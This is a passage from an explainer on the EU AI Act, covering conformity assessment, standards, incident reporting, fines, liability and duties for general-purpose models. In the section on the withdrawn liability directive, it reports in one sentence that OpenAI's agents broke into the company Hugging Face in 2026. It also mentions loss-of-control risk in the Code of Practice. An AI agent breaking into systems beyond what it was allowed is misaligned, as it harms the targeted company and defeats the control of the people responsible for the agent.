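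For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these laws draw on eight standard procedures, which differ in how much they involve an outside body. The amendment confirms that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Where the product law allows it, the manufacturer may rely on harmonised standards instead, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

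Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue that this reliance on other laws neglects risks specific to AI, and they question whether some of the procedures suit AI. Their concern is reasonable because legislators designed the procedures for dangers such as bursting boilers. An assessor who knows how to inspect a pressure valve may never have tested a model that fails only on unusual inputs.

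The Act's preamble defends self-assessment for Annex III systems as a starting point, because professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety and these systems pose different risks. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also criticised outside assessment by private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. Article 43 generally lets the provider choose its notified body. Still, an outside assessor with a reputation to protect is more likely to question a result than the team that built the system.

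The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas without a full legislative procedure. It must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity and how well self-assessment has prevented harm, which it can't judge until authorities have examined many self-assessed systems after sale.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. It doesn't have to do so for changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, if it planned those changes in advance and described them in the technical file. If the CV company replaces its underlying language model, and the change is unplanned and affects compliance, it needs a new assessment. This rule may be hard for the company to apply if its supplier updates the model without telling it.

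### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment. In a self-assessment, the provider does, although an authority can later disagree.

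Suppose the CV tool misjudges 150 of 500 applicants with foreign diplomas. The company retrains it on more foreign CVs, which cuts the number to 50. The company then makes the tool flag diplomas it doesn't recognise, and recruiters correct half of the remaining errors. In the instructions, the company warns the supermarket about the other 25.

The supermarket could catch most of those 25 errors if a recruiter read all 500 CVs for three minutes each, which would take 25 hours. The Act doesn't specify whether it is acceptable to misjudge 25 people to save that time. The CV company has a commercial reason to decide that it is, because it sells its tool by promising to save time, and Article 9 doesn't expressly require it to consult any applicants.

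The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to address the risk that many employers will use the same tool and reject the same people, because that risk comes from its customers' combined choices.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, which analyses the draft Act, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object to the idea behind the rule. The EU promises "trustworthy" AI, but in their view it treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and concluded that the EU's idea of trust is too simple. They warn that how much people trust a system may not match how trustworthy it is.

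The CV tool shows why the two ideas differ. An applicant could accept that the tool makes few mistakes and still have good reason to distrust it, for instance if the supermarket ignores complaints. She could also trust it too much because it has a CE mark, without knowing that the company judged 25 errors acceptable.

Defenders of the product-safety approach reply that no product is free of risk. A law that demanded zero risk would ban even well-made ladders, because people fall off them. It would also ban tools that do better than the people they replace. If recruiters working alone would have misjudged 40 of the 500 applicants, a process that misjudges 25 is an improvement. Article 9 at least requires the provider to record its judgement, so that an authority can challenge it.

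This reply defeats any demand for zero risk, but it doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Someone who climbs a ladder usually benefits from it and can choose another one, whereas the applicant didn't choose the CV tool, and it is the supermarket that saves time by using it. The objection is therefore strongest against letting the provider set the limit alone. An outside body could set the limit for everyone, and the Act's main way to do this is through a technical standard.

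### How a standard makes a duty checkable

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to use one, but according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), systems developed in line with a cited standard have a legal presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts the CV company's compliance would then have to show why following the standard wasn't enough. Without a standard, the company has to justify its own method from the start.

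The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which two engineers could interpret differently. A standard could, for example, require providers to show, with 95% confidence, that a tool wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of suitable applicants in each group. An authority could then check how many applicants the provider tested and how many the tool got wrong.

If the tool made no mistakes, 59 suitable test applicants per group would be enough to show an error rate below 5%. A tool that wrongly rejected 5% of suitable applicants would have only a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of getting all 59 right. To show an error rate below 1%, the company would need 299 applicants without a mistake. Testing 20 people would not be enough to support either claim.

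A standard could also require each provider to set and document its own limit. This would make the duty easy to check but no stricter, since an authority could confirm that the tool met its limit even if that limit was 30%.

Technical committees choose between a common limit and letting each provider set its own, although the choice is partly political. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* states that the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the first standard from the beginning. However, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The European Commission's reply says the group was concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026),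 published on 27 November, then called on the Commission to improve transparency.

### The state of the standards

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the bodies missed that deadline too.

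The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and had published it by the end of July. It became a harmonised standard only in October. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October.

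The European Parliament reported later that month that the rest were still in development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows how far they had got by 10 July:

| Draft standard | Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
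| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Drafters working through comments before a new vote |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

After consultation, a draft still needs revision, approval and publication, and then the Commission has to cite it. EN 18286 took about four months from approval to citation. The drafts on risk management and bias, which matter most to the CV company, could therefore arrive shortly before the December 2027 deadline or after it. In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies a greater role in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament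 and the Council would have to agree to them first.

It is also unclear how much legal protection EN 18286 gives. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), the presumption for high-risk systems covers the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on those systems. The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15. But the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, in Section 3.

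CEN-CENELEC nonetheless presents EN 18286 as a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17. The amendment partly supports this reading because it calls for further standards that give a presumption of conformity with both sections, but it leaves the wording of Article 40's main rule unchanged. In practice, an authority will probably accept EN 18286 as good evidence, however a court later interprets the wording.

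### What a process standard can certify

CEN-CENELEC says EN 18286 translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor could check that the CV company has a procedure for bias tests, that it ran them before the last release and that a named manager approved the results. The company could pass all these checks even if its tool wrongly rejects 15% of suitable applicants.

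A case from the medical device industry shows that a company with a certified quality system can still sell a dangerous product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, certified its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body had no general duty to inspect the implants or search the company's business records, although it had to act on evidence of a problem. PIP deceived its auditors, which most companies don't do, and the EU has since introduced unannounced audits for medical devices.

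A good process still makes some failures less likely. As the hiring audits showed, a language model's bias can vary with the model and the prompt. A company whose procedures require new paired tests after every update to either will probably notice a change in bias before its customers do. The procedures also leave records that help an investigator find out who knew what.

CEN-CENELEC promises that EN 18286 will give consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". That will depend on the results companies demand of their own systems, since recording results in a quality manual doesn't by itself improve them. The planned standards on bias and cybersecurity could address a tool's behaviour more directly if they set tests and limits as well as procedures.

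### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

A provider can't know every setting in which customers will use its system, so Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services, such as schools or hospitals, must do this for systems in every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. The duty also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

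A bank that scores loan applicants must therefore make the assessment, and so must a city council that buys the CV ranker. The supermarket doesn't have to, because selling groceries isn't a public service. But its job applicants need the protection just as much as the council's, and there may well be more of them.

The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own work;
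- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- which specific harms those people may suffer, given what the provider has disclosed;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The city council might apply the provider's general warning to its own town by writing that many local applicants have foreign diplomas, that the tool often misreads them, and that a second employee will read those CVs.

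The deployer must update the assessment when something relevant changes and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it doesn't need the authority's approval before using the system. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon its plan, so a council could accurately describe a serious danger and still go ahead. Other law, including the ban on discrimination, may still stop it.

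*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments. The AI Office developed the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the public can comment on it until 15 January 2027. Once the Commission finalises the template, deployers will have to use it, and it will become an automated online tool.

The amendment also lets deployers refer to, or copy from, an existing data protection impact assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but a council that mostly ticks boxes and copies old text will learn little about its own applicants. The template will be more useful if it calls for evidence, such as error rates for the groups concerned.

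### The dispute over the delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Its main reasons were that standards, guidance, national authorities and assessment arrangements were behind schedule, and that these delays would have greatly increased companies' costs.

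The argument about standards is strong because, on 2 August 2026, the Official Journal cited no harmonised standards for high-risk AI. Standards are voluntary, so a company could have complied without them, but it would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" and "acceptable" meant, and perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived. Several member states weren't ready either. After the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance, Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that they had yet to designate enforcement bodies.

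Well before that, in July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause in an open letter. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The European Union's amendment now describes the burden as "heavier than expected" but gives no new figure. Missing standards raise costs most for small companies, which can't easily pay lawyers to interpret every article.

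In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS expressed concern about the postponement's effect on fundamental rights, given how quickly AI was developing. They asked the legislature to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider package of changes as a rollback of digital rights.

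The delay's drawbacks will last beyond 2027, because the exemption for systems already on the market will now also cover CV tools first sold during the extra sixteen months. Applicants may still face these tools in the 2030s.

Critics can also point out that the delay rewards the institutions that missed their deadlines, and that the new dates don't guarantee that standards will be ready. The Commission had proposed starting the rules once it confirmed that enough support was available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The legislature chose fixed dates instead, to give companies certainty. If the standard on bias still isn't ready in December 2027, the CV company will have to comply without it, unless the legislature postpones the rules again.

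Delay is much easier to justify for some duties than for others. A provider can reasonably ask for a standard before it has to prove that its system's accuracy is appropriate. But the supermarket doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help judge them, and the CV company doesn't need one to enter its name in a database. The legislature could have started those duties in August 2026, much as the EDPB and EDPS suggested, but it postponed them along with the rest.

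## Incidents, fines and compensation after a system is in use

An authority can order changes to a dangerous system even if it meets every requirement, but the authority has to learn of the danger first. The Act therefore makes providers monitor their high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents. These duties cover only high-risk systems, so they will have no effect on Annex III uses until December 2027.

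Prioritising emergency calls is one of those uses. Suppose a call centre's AI system passes its conformity assessment but then ranks a man's heart attack as a minor complaint. The dispatcher follows the ranking, the ambulance arrives too late and the man dies.

### Monitoring and reporting

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still meets the requirements. The provider of the call system might compare the system's rankings with hospital diagnoses every month. The provider describes its method in the monitoring plan, which is part of the technical file.

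The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The European Union's amendment requires only guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That gives providers three months to use it before the rules start.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. An incident or malfunction is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes below. The provider must report it as soon as it establishes that the system caused the outcome or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

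| Outcome | Report due within |
|---|---|
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Someone's health suffers serious harm | 15 days |
| Critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption | 2 days |
| Someone breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |
| Property or the environment suffers serious harm | 15 days |

The word "indirectly" matters because the dispatcher, not the system, sent the ambulance late. The call centre must tell the provider immediately, and the provider has at most ten days to report the death. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

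### A small bias across a million applications

The reporting rules work better for a sudden death than for a harm spread thinly over many people. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same CV tool, and each receives applications from 500 men and 500 equally qualified women. The tool shortlists 10% of the men and 9.5% of the women. Across all one million applications, 2,500 women miss an interview because of the gap.

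No single employer is likely to notice the difference, because each shortlists 50 men and 47.5 women on average, and chance alone typically produces a gap of about nine people. The tool would shortlist more women than men at more than a third of the employers. The rejected women see only their own results, and the provider's deadline doesn't start until somebody becomes aware of the problem.

Even a provider that found the gap could argue that it had nothing to report, because the tool did not break down and unequal results breach equality law only if the employer can't justify them. The Act does cover some spread-out harm. It sets the shortest reporting deadline for "widespread" infringements, which affect people in several member states, but someone still has to discover them.

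Monitoring data could reveal what incident reports miss. The gap expected from chance grows only with the square root of the number of applicants. Across all 1,000 employers, chance would typically produce a gap of about 300 people, but the actual gap is 2,500. A provider that pooled its customers' results could therefore practically rule out chance, and Article 72 already requires providers to analyse performance data.

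This is a good argument for taking Article 72 seriously, but the provider needs data and a reason to look for bias. Article 26 requires deployers to pass on information from their own monitoring "where relevant", which leaves room for dispute. Ethnic bias is harder to find than sex bias because of strict limits on sharing ethnicity data. The provider may also prefer not to look, since a finding could start the 15-day reporting deadline.

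Authorities can counter this by reading the monitoring plan and asking why it contains no comparison between men and women. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The Commission's template could make the problem easier to catch by recommending pooled comparisons between groups.

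### What a regulator can do

After a serious incident, a national authority can inspect the company and demand its records. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, authorities can also monitor systems remotely and access data sets and source code. The Act allows access to source code only when it is necessary and other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

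If the system breaks the rules and presents a risk, Article 79 lets the authority order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A withdrawal only stops further sales, while a recall also takes the system out of use at existing customers, such as a call centre that already has the faulty software, and so would protect the people who phone it. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

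If the call system complied with the Act, the authority would use Article 82 instead. The authority would have to show that the system presents a risk, and one death may not be enough. The provider could reply that human dispatchers misjudge more calls than its system does. The monthly comparison with hospital diagnoses would then be important evidence for both sides.

### National authorities and the AI Office

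National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has had exclusive responsibility for two large groups:

- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group;
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

Exceptions to the first group include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

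If OpenAI sold a CV ranker built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and receive its incident reports, but a national authority would still supervise a supermarket that used the ranker. If a small company built the same ranker on OpenAI's model, the national authority would supervise both that company and the supermarket. An applicant can't be expected to know which regulator is responsible for her case.

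ChatGPT falls under the AI Office on both grounds. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. For systems in the second group, the amendment uses the risk assessments and audits required by that law as the starting point.

Under Articles 75a to 75c, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a court's permission where national law requires it. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and preserve data. It can also close a case by making the company's promises binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

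Central supervision makes sense for systems that one company offers across the whole EU, because 27 authorities could otherwise reach different conclusions about the same software. But the AI Office also enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises. The amendment requires adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure.

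### How many countries are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, published its latest count on 17 June 2026:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Designated both required types of authority | 9 |
| Appointed one type, or announced or drafted plans | 12 |
| Designated none | 6 |

The two types are market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the outside assessors. Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Italy had designated both. Germany, France, Spain and Poland were in the middle group, and Austria and Belgium were among the six with neither. Some have probably made progress since the count, as the lower house of Poland's parliament had passed its law six days before it.

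All 27 countries had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but these rely partly on the market surveillance authorities for documents.

Appointing an authority doesn't guarantee that it can act. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law appointed authorities from August 2025. A year later, Denmark's digital ministry said it was still working out who would supervise the new transparency rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The government's bill had lapsed when the country held an election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the newspaper that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

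The delay does more damage to the bans and transparency duties, which already apply, than to the high-risk rules, which nobody can enforce yet. The Commission can take member states to court for missing the deadline. Member states are also starting to learn from each other. Uuk reports that they compared their experience of market surveillance and the bans at a meeting on 18 November.

### Fines

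Article 99 sets three levels of maximum fine. For most companies, the limit is a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two. The last two columns show the limits for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and for a "small mid-cap", a firm slightly too large to count as medium-sized, with a turnover of €100 million.

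| Breach | Maximum | Turnover of €2 billion | Small mid-cap, €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €35 million |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €3 million |
| False, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €1 million |

The small mid-cap's limits look odd because the 2026 amendment gave such firms the lower limit for the second and third levels but not for banned practices. This firm could therefore face a fine of 35% of its annual turnover for breaking a ban, while a medium-sized firm with €50 million in turnover would face at most €3.5 million for the same breach.

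The Act sets maximum fines. When deciding the amount, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine public bodies, so a city council that misuses a system for ranking CVs may face no fine.

Failing to report a serious incident isn't on Article 99's list of breaches that carry fines at the 3% level, so a national authority may have to rely on its own country's penalties or on the provider's duty to have a reporting procedure. The amendment, however, lets the AI Office impose fines at this level for breaches that aren't on the list.

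The AI Office can also charge a company for each day it fails to comply, for example by refusing an inspection. The limit is 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For the company with €2 billion in annual turnover, that is about €274,000 a day, or €100 million over a year. This gives even a rich company a reason to cooperate, though the company can challenge the penalty before the EU's Court of Justice.

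### What the injured person gets

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. The AI Office has its own complaint form for the systems it supervises and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

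The Act provides no compensation. If the AI Office fines a company, the money goes into the EU's budget. The dead man's family and the rejected applicant have to rely on other laws, which treat their cases very differently.

The family may benefit from the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Manufacturers have been liable for defective products since the 1980s, but it was disputed whether software counted as a product. The revised directive expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

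The family must prove that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the death. They don't have to prove that the provider was careless. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the provider refuses or if the system broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the case is too technically complex for the family to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that is likely. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help the family, but compliance would not automatically protect the provider.

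The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example of this gap in JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

| Harm | Covered by the revised directive? | Other possible claims |
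|---|---|---|
| A man dies because the system ranked his call too low | Yes | Against the call centre, under national law |
| Faulty software deletes someone's family photos | Yes | Under the contract with the seller |
| A wrong credit score makes a mortgage more expensive | No | Under data protection law, if the company breached it |
| A CV tool costs a qualified applicant a job offer | No | Under equality or data protection law, if someone breached it |

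The applicant has a real chance of compensation if the tool discriminated against her. EU law requires effective compensation for sex discrimination at work, and once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it, though those facts are hard to get. If the tool instead misread five years of experience as one, she would have to find a breach of data protection law and prove that it harmed her. She may well get nothing, because she can rarely show that she would have got the job.

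### The withdrawn directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems claim compensation. One of its examples was a job applicant who suffers discrimination from a recruitment tool. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. It would not have made companies liable without fault.

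The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. The issue returned after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate that October in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, parts of which don't apply yet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, has likewise said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

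Kokalari's argument about prevention is reasonable, since it's too early to know how well the AI Act will work. But it doesn't address the demand for compensation, because a company could pay the maximum fine and the rejected applicant would still receive nothing. Opponents of a new directive can more plausibly argue that disclosure orders would expose careful companies to expensive lawsuits, and that national courts can already award damages. The argument about national courts is weakest for applicants, who usually can't see the evidence they need to sue.

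A new liability law could also go further than the old proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, wants it to cover the development and testing of AI. The revised Product Liability Directive would not help a business harmed by a model still in testing, because it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service and does not compensate businesses for their losses.

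## General-purpose models and the rules on large-scale risks

A supermarket may rank job applicants with the same language model that a criminal uses to look for weaknesses in the supermarket's payment system. The Act lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use, but it doesn't list the attack, and the criminal won't declare an intended purpose or write a risk assessment.

The large-scale risks of general-purpose models come from what the models can do. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen points out that a major software vulnerability can cost over €1 million on the grey market. Advanced AI can work out how to exploit one in minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost. A company's own security staff can use the same ability to find and fix the flaw first, so banning it would hurt them too.

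A separate chapter of the Act places duties on the developer of a general-purpose model, however its customers use it. The 2026 amendment did not delay these duties, as the National Law Review notes, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Which models pose a systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread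 at scale through products built on the model.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter this category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the model's size, its training data and the computation used.

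Lawyers disagree about whether strong capabilities are enough to classify a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. This could matter when a model passes the threshold, because Article 52 lets its provider argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk, though the Commission can reject the argument.

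| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Providers whose models reach the threshold | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| 53 | Providers of all general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| 54 | Providers outside the EU | Appoint a representative in the EU |
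| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but not from Article 55. It requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to get dangerous help from the model. The security duty covers both the model and the hardware it runs on, since a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards. Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk may remain, and the provider needs no approval before releasing the model.

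### What the threshold catches and misses

A common rule of thumb gives the training computation of a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The first row below describes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, and the other two describe invented models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10^25? |
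|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Medium model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Small model, trained for longer | 30 billion | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 | No |

Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A training run of that size would be large for a university but modest for a leading developer.

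The research organisation Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, up to about mid-2025. Training one of them, Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, 46 times the threshold. The leading models of late 2026 are almost certainly over it too, though developers often don't publish the figures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

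Many of these models will be well behind the leading models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already used about twice the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

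Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt most of the older models. Of those with an Epoch AI estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 used more compute than that. But a higher threshold would also exempt more of the smaller models that are highly capable. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were built to reason through problems step by step, probably fell below even the present threshold.

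Training methods also improve. If they halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B in 2026 with 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The new model would be as useful to an attacker as the old one, but the Act would not presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the threshold also excludes the computation a model uses after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. The paper cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list this extra computation among four ways to reach frontier capabilities without crossing the threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model.

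The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, a biology model trained with only a tenth of the threshold compute. This power is useful, but the Commission has to notice the model first, and a provider below the threshold has little reason to volunteer. The Commission also can't designate a model that is too specialised to count as general-purpose.

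Outsiders can't easily check whether a model exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.5 × 10^25. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators have no independent technical means of verifying the computation that developers report.

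Despite these faults, the threshold has one great advantage over a test of capabilities, because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. Recital 111, on Mishcon de Reya's site, calls for capability benchmarks alongside it. Using both would make more sense than only raising the threshold, since a benchmark could identify a small model with unusual skills.

### The Code of Practice

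Article 55 is brief, so developers need guidance on how to comply. Thirteen independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
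- cyber offence, such as help with attacks on infrastructure;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour at scale.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Before the Code was finished, Benifei and Artigas (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, joined other negotiators of the Act in asking for a "clear, concrete and strong" text that protected health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The final Code is fairly concrete about the four named risks. Its protection against other risks, such as discrimination by a model that thousands of employers use, depends largely on whether the company itself identifies them as systemic.

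The company first writes a safety and security framework. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, the framework is meant to ensure that the systemic risks from the company's models are "acceptable". It sets out risk tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and the safeguards required for each tier.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must also assign responsibility for risk to people in four roles: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

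According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it places each model on the market. The report must describe the model's systemic risks, the signatory's analysis of them and what it did to reduce them. The high-risk rules require less of the CV company, which has to send its technical file to an authority only if one asks.

Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model as well. They are exempt if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none.

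The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents after a model's release. According to BCLP, these include two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### What a signatory decides for itself

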